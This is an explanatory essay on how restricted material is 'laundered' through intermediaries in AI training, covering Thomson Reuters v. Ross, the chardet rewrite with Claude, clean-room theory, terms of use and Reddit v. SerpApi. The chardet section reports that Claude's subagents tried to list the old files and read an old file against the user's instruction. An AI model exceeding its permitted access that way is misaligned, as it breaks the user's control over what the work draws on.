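# Laundering restricted content through intermediaries in AI training and deployment

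## Rules tied to a source, and what counts as evading them

In AI development, laundering restricted content means passing material through an intermediary so that someone can use it despite a rule about its source. Ross Intelligence, a start-up building a legal search engine, asked to license the contents of the legal database Westlaw. Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, refused because the two companies competed. Judge Stephanos Bibas recounted in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2025) that Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from a contractor, LegalEase, whose lawyers had written the memos' legal questions from Westlaw's summaries of court decisions.

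Thomson Reuters does not let users use Westlaw to develop a competing platform, according to the same court's earlier opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023). That is a source-based rule, which permits or forbids using material because of its provenance, meaning where it came from and what happened to it on the way. A content-based rule permits or forbids material because of what it contains or enables, whatever its provenance.

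AI developers face both source-based and content-based rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most commercial providers of language models forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. Training such a model on a sentence breaks those terms if the provider's model wrote it, but not if a person independently wrote the same words. European data-protection law gives people a right to have their records deleted, and once a company has trained a model on those particular records, this becomes a demand to remove them from the model. Both rules are source-based. Developers apply content-based rules when they try to rid a model of toxic language or of knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon, since it doesn't matter which article or forum post the model learned it from.

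### Three conditions

Laundering happens when three conditions hold together. First, a rule based on the material's source forbids a particular person from using it in a particular way. Second, an intermediary (a person, company, dataset, model or processing step) transforms the material or simply passes it on. Third, the material keeps its value, but its link to the source is hidden or cut.

Other writers have used narrower definitions. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a model provider that rewrites proprietary text into versions with the same meaning, trains on the rewrites, and can later claim that it never used the originals. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a succession of models, each trained on the outputs of the one before, until an author can no longer prove that her book was in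 the first model's training data. Neither definition would cover a contractor with a staff of lawyers. The wider definition covers all three cases because in each one the rule fails when whoever tries to enforce it looks for the source and does not find it.

Four cases show where the boundaries lie.

Independent discovery meets none of the conditions. For example, a programmer might write code that matches a published, restrictively licensed routine line for line without ever having seen it. Her code did not come from the restricted work, so there is no intermediary and no link to hide. Copyright law reaches the same result by considering access, the opportunity to see or copy the original. Mukherjee and Chang explain that without access, courts typically attribute even uncanny similarity to coincidence. But someone laundering code would also claim independent discovery, and the finished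 code may look the same either way.

A licensed reseller comes closer. Suppose a company buys rights to a newspaper archive, including the right to sublicense, and sells access to AI developers. The archive is restricted, and the articles keep their value after passing through an intermediary. But the contract names the archive, and anyone who asks can trace the articles back to it, so the link to the source is intact and this is ordinary trade. If the reseller had no right to sublicense and sold the articles as "web text", all three conditions would hold, even if the files were the same.

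Honest anonymisation is a harder case because, on a quick reading, it meets every condition for laundering. Suppose a hospital holds patient records under a privacy rule, removes whatever identifies the patients, and gives researchers the rest. The records were restricted, and the hospital transformed them in a way that kept their scientific value but removed the link to each patient. If the rule forbids only the use of records that identify someone, it doesn't cover what the researchers receive, and removing the link is how the hospital complies. But if a patient had refused any research use, sharing her record would still be a breach, and removing her name would make it harder for her to discover.

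A student who learns chemistry from a pirated textbook and then passes an exam has not laundered the book's content. The student's memory is an intermediary between the book and the answers, the knowledge keeps its value, and no examiner could tell from the answers which book the student used. But copyright covers the author's expression and leaves facts free, so although the student (or whoever made the copy) broke a rule in obtaining the book, writing down the boiling point of ethanol broke no further rule. A confidentiality agreement can cover the information itself. If an employee under such an agreement memorises a secret formula and dictates it to a rival, the employee has laundered it.

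In the last two cases, whether laundering occurred depends mostly on the restriction. The rule must cover what arrives at the end of the chain as well as the original material. People who accuse each other of laundering often agree about every event in the chain but disagree about whether the rule covers the result.

None of the three conditions includes a motive, though both published definitions do. Li and colleagues describe a provider that rewrites text in order to obscure its provenance, and Mukherjee and Chang describe pipelines that serve "to systematically erase provenance". Engineers often rewrite training text to clean it up or vary its style, and it seems unfair to treat them like someone who is deliberately hiding a source. But the rights holder loses as much either way, and an outsider is unlikely to be able to prove why a company added a processing step. A safeguard that relies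 on finding the source also fails just as badly when the source was lost by accident.

Motive therefore fits better in the judgment of blame than in the definition of laundering. American copyright law makes a similar distinction. When Bibas rejected Ross's defense of innocent infringement, he noted that such a defense can limit damages but not liability. The drawback of leaving motive out of the definition is that "laundering", which sounds like an accusation, will sometimes apply to people who did not intend to evade a rule.

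### Two identical files

A developer could have two byte-for-byte identical text files of the same novel, one supplied by the publisher under a licence that allows training and the other from a pirate site. The developer may train only on the licensed copy, even though training on either copy with the same settings and random seed would produce the same model.

A US district court considered a similar issue in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. It found the training of language models transformative enough that it could qualify as fair use, the defence that excuses some unlicensed copying. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts that liability still arose from how the company had obtained the books. Mukherjee and Chang read the court's order as saying that buying a copy afterwards did not remove liability for the earlier piracy, even though the purchased copy would contain the same text. The case ended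 in a 2025 settlement of about $1.5 billion.

The classic treatment of the puzzle, Matthew Skala's *What Colour are your bits?* (2004), predates language models. Skala describes a friend who recorded John Cage's silent composition *4'33"* as an MP3. The friend could easily have compressed a file of zeroes of the right length. Instead, he ran a software synthesiser through a performance with the volume at zero, because Cage had specified how the silence has to come about. Compressing zeroes would have produced the same file, bit for bit, but he maintained, as an elaborate joke, that only his file was a recording of *4'33"*.

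Skala calls the supposed difference Colour, after a role-playing game in which every object has a colour-coded security level. Colour covers who made the bits, where they came from and whether they are copies of other bits. A computer scientist sees the two files as the same file, while a lawyer sees an ordinary difference that may decide the case. Skala's central claim is that Colour is not a mathematical function of the bits. Any procedure *f* that reads a file and returns "allowed" or "forbidden" must give the same answer for identical files *x* and *y*, so *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*). But one of these files is allowed and the other forbidden, so *f* is wrong about one of them.

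A program named Monolith combined a copyrighted file *m* with a public file *k* by exclusive-or, an operation that compares two files bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The output, *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, looks like noise, but combining it with *k* again restores the original, since *c* ⊕ *k* = *m*. The idea was that nobody can own noise, so anyone could distribute *c* and let others rebuild *m*. Skala replies that the scheme switches between mathematical and legal rules as convenient. Under the legal rules, *c* remains under copyright however much it is scrambled, because it came from a copyrighted file.

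Some programmers answered that copyright would then spread to everything, because any file can be turned into any other by an exclusive-or with a suitable third file. Skala replied, "You could create the file randomly, but you didn't." The objection rests on confusing how a file could have been made with how it was made. Skala's reply seems right, and it refutes the claim that source-based rules are incoherent, though it doesn't make them easier to enforce.

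One response is to attach a label to the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines data provenance as a historical record of where data comes from and how it has been processed. Such a record is useful, but it is separate from the data's actual history, and anybody handling the file can strip out or rewrite its tags, which in Skala's terms are "just more bits".

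Inspecting a file can supply evidence about whether someone followed a source-based rule, but it cannot settle the question. If a memo repeats forty unusual words from a restricted text, coincidence is hard to believe, and courts do sometimes infer access from striking similarity. But that inference depends on background facts about how such files usually come to exist, and the rest of the proof has to come from invoices, download logs and witnesses. Content-based rules are different in principle. For example, whether a program contains a virus depends on the program alone, though the answer may be impossible to compute.

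That difficulty is one reason people use rules about a source when their concern is the content. Skala observes that the owner of a computer that may be infected reinstalls from the original disks and distrusts every other copy, because it is easy to track which copies might be infected by their origin but hard to test whether they are. Similarly, a developer might exclude a whole website from training because some of its pages explain how to write malware. If a page from that site comes back through an intermediary, it gets past the exclusion, though a check on its content might still stop it.

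### What happens to material inside a model

A language model raises the difficulty a step further, because after training there may be no file to inspect at all. The model consists of weights, which are numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts them repeatedly on the basis of examples, usually by having the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The loss measures how badly it predicted. For a text of *n* tokens the usual formula is

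$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Models partly memorise their training text, so the loss on that text is often lower than on comparable text they never saw. Membership inference, the statistical test of whether a model trained on a particular text, relies on this gap, as Li and colleagues explain.

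Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually more capable. The student's developer can do this without the teacher's weights, using a large collection of questions and the teacher's answers, which anyone with an account can gather.

Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated or rewritten. Developers use it when good human text is scarce, and partly because it seems to avoid the unsettled law on scraping the web. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that it does not fully avoid the problem, because developers need to check the licence on the model that generated the data as much as the licence on the human text it replaces. Synthetic data overlaps with distillation, since a teacher model's answers are also synthetic data.

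Unlearning, in the broad sense, is any attempt to remove material from a model after training. The developer supplies a forget set, which contains the documents or facts to remove. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers use the word for two different problems. Untraining reverses the effect of training on the documents in the forget set, so that the model resembles one that was never trained on them. If other training documents taught the same facts, even perfect untraining leaves those facts in the model. Unlearning in the narrow sense removes the knowledge or behaviour, including anything learned from documents outside the forget set. A developer would naturally use untraining to carry out a source-based rule and narrow unlearning for a content-based one.

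A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a generator places in its output and that someone with the key can detect. In a common design, the key determines a set of favoured tokens at each step, and the generator picks from that set somewhat more often than chance would. Individual sentences look normal, but the excess becomes measurable over a long enough passage. Because the pattern is in the choice of words rather than in a label on the file, copying the text also copies the pattern.

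These techniques all have ordinary, legitimate uses. Each one also either lets restricted material get past a source-based rule or is a point where someone might try to stop it.

| Route | Restricted source | Intermediary | Rule evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned work | Westlaw's summaries of court decisions | A contractor's memo writers | No use of Westlaw to build a competing platform |
| Distillation | A commercial model's outputs | A dataset of answers that someone else collected | Terms against training competing models |
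| Synthetic data | Text under a restrictive licence | A model that rewrites the text | The licence on the original |
| Unlearning | Documents in the forget set | A paraphrase left in the training data | An order to remove the documents |
| Watermarking | Watermarked output of a particular model | A rewriting tool, or a student model | A ban on using or passing on that model's output |

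## Copied or independently made: contractors and coding tools as intermediaries

Copyright law has a well-developed test for whether material that passed through other hands was copied. Courts treat a work as derived from an earlier one if its maker had access to the earlier work and the result resembles it in protected expression, meaning the author's own wording, drawing or arrangement. Copyright does not protect ideas or facts. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) explains that copyright may cover a cookbook's text and photographs but not the method of cooking a dish.

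Courts use similarity twice in this test. First, if the maker had access to the earlier work and the two works resemble each other more than chance would explain, a court can infer copying without a witness. The court then asks whether the maker took enough protected expression to infringe, since copying only facts or ideas is not infringement.

### The clean room

A company that wants to build a compatible version of a rival's product has a problem of proof. Its engineers must study the original to learn what it does, and afterwards any resemblance looks like copying. A clean room solves this by splitting the work between two teams. The first team examines the original and writes a specification, which describes what the product does but contains none of its code. The second team, whose members have never seen the original, builds a new product from the specification alone. Compaq used this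 method in 1982 to clone the BIOS, the built-in start-up software of IBM's personal computer, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation of code?*

If the separation holds, the second team had no access to the original's expression, so any remaining similarity must come from the task itself or from coincidence. The clean room doesn't show that the product owes nothing to the original. Compaq's version was valuable because it behaved like IBM's. But copyright leaves that behaviour free, so the rule doesn't cover what reaches the end of the chain, and a properly run clean room is not laundering. (A contract that forbids reverse engineering could change the answer.)

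The proof fails if the specification contains some of the original's code, or if someone on the second team already knew the original. A clean room is a way of preparing evidence, but copyright law doesn't require one, and a company that never set one up can still argue that its product isn't similar enough to infringe.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross already had about ten million judicial opinions, which are free of copyright, but its search engine also needed examples of which passages answer which questions. After Thomson Reuters turned Ross down, LegalEase and its subcontractor Morae Global supplied those examples in the 25,000 memos. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from opinions. The writers labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant, and based many of the questions on Westlaw's summaries, known as headnotes. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves,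 who wrote the appeal court's opinion, noted that the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

In its guide, LegalEase showed its lawyers how to turn headnotes into questions but told them not to just copy and paste, according to Bibas. Their changes could still be slight. The real headnotes and questions are under seal, so Bibas made up an example from a Supreme Court opinion on originality. His headnote defines originality "for copyright purposes", and his memo question is the same sentence with a question mark. The Supreme Court's sentence is structured differently.

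The judicial opinion serves as a control. A lawyer who wrote a question from the opinion alone would probably stay closer to its wording than to that of a headnote she had never read. If the question follows the headnote where the headnote departs from the opinion, the headnote is the more likely source. Both sides agreed that LegalEase had access to Westlaw and used it, so Bibas needed only similarity to find copying.

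Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely matched memo questions and differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas compared them one by one and found 2,243, or 79%, where the copying was so obvious that no reasonable jury could disagree. He left the other 587 for trial. The 79% does not apply to all 21,787 headnotes that Thomson Reuters accused Ross of infringing, because the expert had picked this batch for its resemblance to the memo questions. Bibas also declined to rule on headnotes that quoted an opinion verbatim. For those, comparing the texts cannot show whether the writer used the headnote or the opinion.

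Ross also argued fair use. Its customers never saw a headnote, because Ross had turned the memos into numerical data and the finished search engine returned only passages from opinions. Courts had excused such intermediate copying in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) and *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), accepting that the companies needed to copy a rival's program to study its unprotected functions. Bibas found no such need, because Ross could have written its own questions, or hired LegalEase to write them, without using Westlaw's headnotes. He also gave weight to Ross's plan to compete with Westlaw and to the harm its copying could do to a potential market for AI training data.

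On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed his order, in the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Montgomery-Reeves held that the headnotes were original because Westlaw's editors had to choose which point to state, which facts to include and how to phrase them. She accepted that Ross's use differed slightly from Westlaw's because training was an intermediate step, but called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work...* (2026).

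The appeal did not settle when a buyer is responsible for its contractor's copying. Ross did not contest that the acts of LegalEase and Morae Global were attributable to it, or that they had copied headnotes, and the court reviewed only originality and fair use. Bibas left in place his 2023 rulings on contributory and vicarious liability, which cover people who knowingly help someone else infringe or who profit from infringement they could have stopped. The ruling therefore gives little guidance about a developer who buys a finished dataset from a vendor with many customers, gives no instructions and never learns how the vendor made it, whereas Ross had commissioned its memos after trying to license the original.

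The fact that makes the case look most like laundering is that Ross went to LegalEase after being refused a licence. Bibas conceded that a jury might see this as bad faith, but he rejected fair use without relying on it. Thomson Reuters argued bad faith on appeal, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*.

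Critics of the ruling mostly deny that the headnotes deserved protection. Authors Alliance, a group that favours wide access to authors' work, wrote in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) that it was nearly impossible to find creativity in any individual headnote on the public evidence. It relied on the merger doctrine, under which wording loses protection if there are only a few ways to state the fact it expresses. Bibas had rejected this defence because there are many ways to express a point of law. Authors Alliance replied that he had misunderstood the doctrine, and it made the same complaint about the appeal court in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

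The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, defended copyright in the headnotes. Its *Amicus Briefs in 'Thomson Reuters v. Ross' Case Urge Application of Established Standards of Copyrightability, Fair Use* described an amicus brief that warned publishers would stop writing headnotes if competitors could copy them freely. The brief also noted that LexisNexis, a direct competitor of Westlaw, supported Thomson Reuters's claim. If a rival can write its own headnotes, copyright in Westlaw's hardly creates a monopoly in the law.

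Bibas's comparison partly answers the merger argument. Each of the 2,243 headnotes departed from the opinion's wording, so there were at least two ways to state the point. But two is not many, and almost any fact can be stated in more than one way, so Authors Alliance is right that alternatives alone can't defeat merger. A better test would compare LexisNexis's headnotes with Westlaw's on the same opinions. If editors working separately often write nearly the same sentence, both the claim to originality and the inference of copying would be weaker.

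### The chardet relicensing

In the chardet dispute of March 2026, a language model did the work that LegalEase's lawyers had done for Ross. Chardet is a Python library, downloaded over 130 million times a month, that guesses which character encoding a piece of text uses. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a "copyleft" licence that lets anyone change the code but requires modified versions to keep the same licence. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet for over 12 years, wanted to get it into Python's standard library, but the LGPL was an obstacle. In 2021 he wrote that there was no way to relicense it, as Corbet (2026) recalls in *The relicensing of chardet*. Five years later he had Anthropic's model Claude rewrite it in five days and released the result as version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, which lets people use the code in closed-source products.

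Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to do this. In a statement that Willison quotes, he called the "complete rewrite" irrelevant because its makers had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code". Blanchard conceded that he had not kept the strict separation of a clean room, but said the separation is only a way to ensure that new code isn't derived from old code. He said he could show his code's independence directly by measuring the result.

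Blanchard's main measurement came from JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names and compares the remaining sequence of code tokens. Versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 had an average similarity of 0.04% and a maximum of 1.30%. The matches totalled 47 tokens, in places such as import statements and the set-up of a command-line tool. Most earlier releases were 80 to 99% similar to the one before. The maximum is more informative than the average. For example, between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 the average fell to 3.3% because Blanchard had added a lot of new training code, but the detection code carried over unchanged and the maximum stayed at 80%.

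Blanchard also reported that Git, the version-control system, attributed none of the 3,931 lines in the new release to Pilgrim, compared with 1,207 in version 6.0.0. This is weaker evidence, since Git can trace moved or copied lines but not rewritten ones.

Corbet raised a more general problem with such scores. If a model translated chardet into Lisp, a similarity checker would find almost nothing in common, yet most people would agree that the Lisp version derived from the original. American courts compare the structure of programs as well as their text, after setting aside ideas, standard idioms and anything the task requires. Blanchard's case is stronger when structure is considered too. The old program ran many "probers" in parallel, each keeping a running score for an encoding, and a translation would have kept them. The new program instead passes the text through twelve stages in sequence.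 But Blanchard made this comparison himself, and he had an obvious interest in the outcome.

Blanchard also published the transcripts of his sessions with Claude, which make the process look less clean than his first account did. He had started from an empty repository and told Claude not to look at the existing code. On the first day, one of Claude's subagents (helpers that it starts for parts of a task) tried to list the old files, and he blocked it. He then gave Claude some old files that he had written entirely or mostly himself, so that it could reuse the facts in them. Later, after Claude had written and saved the new detection engine, subagents read all of an old file of about 567 lines without his asking. Git attributed 510 of those lines to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim, but Blanchard acknowledged that the file contained design patterns from the original Mozilla code on which Pilgrim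 had based chardet. The transcripts don't show Claude or its subagents reading the old core detection files.

Keeping those files away from Claude during the rewrite could not remove what it had learned in training. Blanchard says Claude's training data included chardet. When he asked it to describe the library from memory, it explained the design in detail but got a formula wrong, left out several components and invented names for others. He concluded that Claude had learned the architecture well but had not reliably memorized the code. His conclusion seems fair, though a model that makes mistakes when describing code might still reproduce particular passages when writing it.

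Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, saw no basis for requiring the new release to carry the LGPL. In a comment that Willison quotes, he said that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any copyrightable expression surviving from earlier versions. He added that he would probably not have chosen the MIT licence himself. His view fits the legal test, which requires similarity in what copyright protects, not just exposure to the original. But it was an informed opinion about what the objectors had shown so far, and no court had ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite when Blanchard published his account.

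### Access, similarity and separation

| Case | Access to the original | Similarity of the result | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaq's BIOS | The first team only | Same behaviour, independently written code | Two teams with a specification between them |
| Ross's memos | The contractor's writers used Westlaw | 2,243 questions followed headnotes more closely than opinions | None between the headnotes and the writers |
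| Chardet 7 | Blanchard knew the code, and Claude had seen it in training and read some files | At most 1.30% in JPlag, with a new architecture | An empty repository and instructions that subagents did not always follow |

Access was clear in both modern cases, so each depended on similarity. Thomson Reuters won by comparing texts, and Blanchard's main defence is the same kind of comparison. Rewording can defeat such a comparison, so the Ross ruling gives owners only limited reassurance. If LegalEase had asked a language model to reword every question thoroughly, far fewer than 2,243 questions would have matched a headnote. The memos would have been nearly as useful for training, because they would still have linked each point of law to the passage that Westlaw's editors had chosen. Thomson Reuters would have had to rely on LegalEase's records or argue that Ross had copied the editors' selection.

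Many people drew a similar lesson from chardet. Blanchard reports a common objection that anyone could have a model describe a copyleft program, have a fresh session of the model rewrite it from the description, and release the new code under any licence. He accepts that the concern is legitimate but argues that companies have long done the same with two teams of engineers, and that AI has only made it cheap. The comparison holds only if the model hasn't already learned the program in training.

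### Whether a model can be the second team

A model trained on nearly all public code cannot, for most of that code, be the second team of a clean room in the ordinary sense. Members of that team must never have seen the original, and starting a new session clears the model's working text but leaves its weights unchanged. Blanchard argues that having the old code in the working text is the more serious exposure, because the model can copy it directly, whereas training blends each file with millions of others. This distinction of degree is sensible, but a clean room guarantees that the second team had no exposure at all.

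Cohen proves that controlling the specification is not enough to prevent copying when the model was trained on the original. He calls a training method "tainted" if it lets some fixed user copy works from any training dataset while knowing only their unprotected ideas. His example is a model with a hidden lookup table that returns a work when someone enters its ideas. A clean-room specification is a list of such ideas, so the model would return the original code word for word even if the specification's writer had carefully left it out. Cohen constructed this model for his proof, and it is not evidence that Claude behaves this way.

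He then offers a definition that doesn't require the model to be ignorant of the work. Let *D* be the training dataset and *c* a copyrighted work. Cohen defines scrub(*D*, *c*) as the dataset that remains after someone removes *c* and every item that stems from it, such as a translation or a modified version. One can then compare two situations:

- In the real world, the user works with a model trained on *D*.
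- In the imagined clean room, the same user works with a model trained on scrub(*D*, *c*).

A user is β-blameless if, for every copyrighted work *c*, including works that have left no trace in *D*, the user's probability of producing something substantially similar to *c* in the clean room is at most β. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a κ probability of copying any copyrighted work in the real world. This means that someone who is unlikely to copy a work when using a model that never saw it is also unlikely to copy it when using the model that did.

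Cohen proves that differential privacy can provide this guarantee. Differentially private training adds noise so that including or removing any one item changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of about *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. The dataset must also be "golden", which means that at most one item in it stems from any given copyrighted work. The risk of copying is then at most roughly

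$$\kappa \approx e^{\varepsilon}\,\beta\,N_D,$$

where *N*<sub>D</sub> is the number of copyrighted works to which the dataset gives access. For ε = 5 and 200,000 works, the multiplier is about 30 million. To guarantee even a one-in-ten risk, a user would need β to be about 3 × 10⁻⁹, close to the lower of the two values, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, that Cohen conjectures a careful person could achieve. He describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest because the risk grows with the number of works.

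Public code is also far from a golden dataset, in which no two items stem from the same work. Blanchard's similarity tests alone covered 19 versions of chardet, and other projects may include more copies. If *k* items stem from the same work, the standard bound for differential privacy grows from *e*^ε to *e*^(*k*ε). With ε = 5, ten copies raise it from about 148 to about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to guarantee anything.

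Cohen's definition clarifies what Blanchard would need to show. His long experience with the old code would not disqualify him, because the definition lets users know copyrighted works as long as they can avoid copying them. He would need to compare the chardet he produced with Claude to what he would have produced with a Claude trained without chardet or anything that stems from it. Nobody outside Anthropic could train that second model, and even Anthropic would first have to find every derivative. Cohen also doesn't claim that meeting his definition would protect anyone in court.

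If a program's source code is secret, however, it won't be in the training data of a model trained only on public code. That model could be a genuine second team if the specification also contained none of the code. Willison expects disputes like the one over chardet to reach commercial software, where companies have the money to sue. A developer who used a model to copy the behaviour of a closed program could then have a stronger defence than Blanchard, who rewrote published code.

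## Whether a licence or contract binds someone who never agreed to it

A contract binds only those who agreed to it, whereas copyright applies to everyone who copies a protected work, including people who have never dealt with its owner. Many source-based rules in AI are contracts, so handing the material to someone who never agreed to them may be enough to get around them.

Suppose A opens an account with a model provider and accepts terms that forbid using the model's outputs to train a competitor. A collects ten thousand answers and posts them on a public website. B, who has no account and has never seen the terms, downloads the answers and trains a competing model on them.

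If A had posted ten thousand pages of a living novelist's work, the novelist could sue B for copying them. B could argue fair use, but it couldn't defend itself by saying it had never agreed to anything. US copyright law requires a human author, however, so the provider probably owns no copyright in the model's answers. If one answer reproduced a page of a novel, the novelist would own the copyright in that page, not the provider.

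Contract law gives the provider no claim against B either. The provider could sue A, but A hasn't trained a model, and posting the answers is a breach only if the terms also forbid it. Even if they do, A may be a student who can't pay damages, and a judgment against A would not require B to delete anything.

### Terms that forbid training on outputs

Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that such terms have little legal force. They compared the terms of eight models and found that all limited competition or reverse engineering in some way. Microsoft's terms for Copilot were among the broadest, barring customers from using its data to improve any other AI service, even indirectly. Meta banned using Llama 2's outputs to improve other language models. With Llama 3.1, it dropped the ban and instead required developers of derivative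 models to begin the models' names with "Llama".

Several providers disclaim any rights in what the model writes, or assign them to the user, but forbid that user to compete with them. The argument is that without copyright, the restriction cannot pass to B along with the text. Henderson and Lemley write that terms of use do not "run with" the output, a phrase from property law, where some restrictions on land bind every later owner.

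Even A may have a defence. The federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, a doctrine called preemption. Some US courts apply it to contracts and refuse to enforce a promise not to copy material that copyright law allows people to copy, while others enforce the promise. A could also argue that a ban on competition violates antitrust law.

Henderson and Lemley compare the provider to a dictionary publisher who tries to control what readers do with the words they learned. The comparison is a little unfair for A, who accepted the terms, but it fits B well.

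The same weakness affects open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download under a licence. A copyright licence permits something that would otherwise infringe copyright, so a person who ignores its conditions can be liable without having agreed to them. The LGPL on chardet relied on this rule. But if weights are purely functional numbers that copyright doesn't protect, there is nothing to infringe, and the licence is at most a contract with whoever accepted it.

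When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction under these terms, although violations were common and often public. Stanford researchers, for example, had openly trained a small model, Alpaca, on ChatGPT's answers. Henderson and Lemley suspect that companies held back because they doubted they would win. That's plausible, but suing a university lab also brings bad publicity and little money, and a company defending its own use of other people's writing may not want to argue in court that training on someone else's text is wrong.

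### Claims that can reach a third party

Providers have other legal claims, some of which can reach people who never accepted the terms. They depend on what B did or knew.

*Interference with contract* applies when someone knows about a contract and deliberately induces a party to break it. The provider has a reasonable case against B if B paid A to collect the answers, knowing that A's terms forbade it, but no such case if B came across the answers on a website.

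*Fraud* requires a false statement on which the provider relied. A competitor who opens accounts under invented names to hide its identity might be liable. Preemption is less of a threat to that claim because the wrong is the lie rather than the copying. But B told no lies and never spoke to the provider.

*Computer-access law* is mainly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids entering a computer system without authorisation. The Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people who may enter part of a system do not violate the act merely by using what they find there for a forbidden purpose. A had a valid account, and B visited only a public website. The act fits better when a banned user gets back in under another identity.

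*Trade secret law* comes closest to a restriction that binds later recipients of the material. Someone who acquires a secret can be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that their supplier was breaking a duty of confidence. However, a provider that sells answers to anyone with an account will struggle to show that they are secret, and any secrecy certainly ends when A posts them. Federal law also permits reverse engineering. The claim would be stronger for material that the provider never shows to customers, such as the model's weights.

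Henderson and Lemley think computer-access law and most related claims are unlikely to help providers. They may be too pessimistic about claims against a competitor who organises the whole chain, for example by running a distillation campaign through false accounts, because that competitor has lied and knows the terms. Their argument is much harder to answer when a stranger found the data and trained a model on it.

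### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

Reddit, a discussion site, sells AI companies access to its users' posts, and Google and OpenAI have signed agreements. SerpApi sells the results of automated Google searches. One of its customers is Perplexity, whose "answer engine" writes replies based on web pages. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that SerpApi and two other scraping companies could not get past the defences on Reddit's site, so they took the posts from Google's search results.

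Reddit alleged that in two weeks of July 2025 the three companies gathered almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material. To find out where Perplexity was getting its data, Reddit created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach. Within hours, Perplexity's answer engine could reproduce the contents. This is good evidence that the text came through Google, though it doesn't show which scraper supplied it. Reddit also said that Perplexity cited Reddit forty times as often after receiving a letter telling it to stop.

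Reddit's earlier lawsuit against Anthropic included a claim for breach of contract. Its case against SerpApi and Perplexity relied mainly on Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing a technological measure that controls access to copyrighted works. Section 1201 suits a case about an intermediary because it applies to anyone who bypasses such a measure, whether or not they agreed to any terms.

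This part of the DMCA does require a technical barrier, however. Sookman (2025) reports that in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, a New York judge ruled in December 2025 that ignoring a robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers should stay away from on a website, does not violate it. Reddit pointed instead to SearchGuard, a Google system that tries to block automated searches, partly by setting puzzles that are easy for people and hard for programs.

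Perplexity argued that merely buying scraped data cannot create liability under the DMCA, and mocked the "daisy chain" of steps between itself and the alleged wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). SerpApi challenged Reddit's right to sue. Under Reddit's user agreement, users own their posts and Reddit holds only a non-exclusive licence, according to PPC Land.

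On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's DMCA claims proceed. Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), sets out his reasoning. The statute lets "any person injured" sue, so Reddit did not need to own every post. It had also written tens of thousands of posts and comments itself. SearchGuard could count as an access control even though human visitors can read the same results freely. Engelmayer compared it to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents.

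The judge also rejected Perplexity's claim to be a mere customer. Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity set the search parameters and ran the queries itself, which would make it a direct user of the circumvention tool. This reasoning might not have helped Reddit if Perplexity had bought a finished file of scraped posts. As in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the buyer was so closely involved that the court did not have to decide how to treat a less involved buyer.

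Engelmayer dismissed three claims. He rejected one, under a different part of Section 1201 about tools for defeating copy protection, because SearchGuard controls who can access the material and not what they do with it afterwards. He found the other two, for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, preempted because he saw them as complaints about unauthorised copying brought under state law. He did not dismiss a claim that the defendants had conspired to circumvent SearchGuard. Sookman reports that the judge in *Ziff Davis* likewise rejected an unjust enrichment claim over training. Both rulings support Henderson and Lemley's warning about preemption, although neither involved a contract that the defendant had signed.

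At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Reddit still has to prove them.

### Google v. SerpApi

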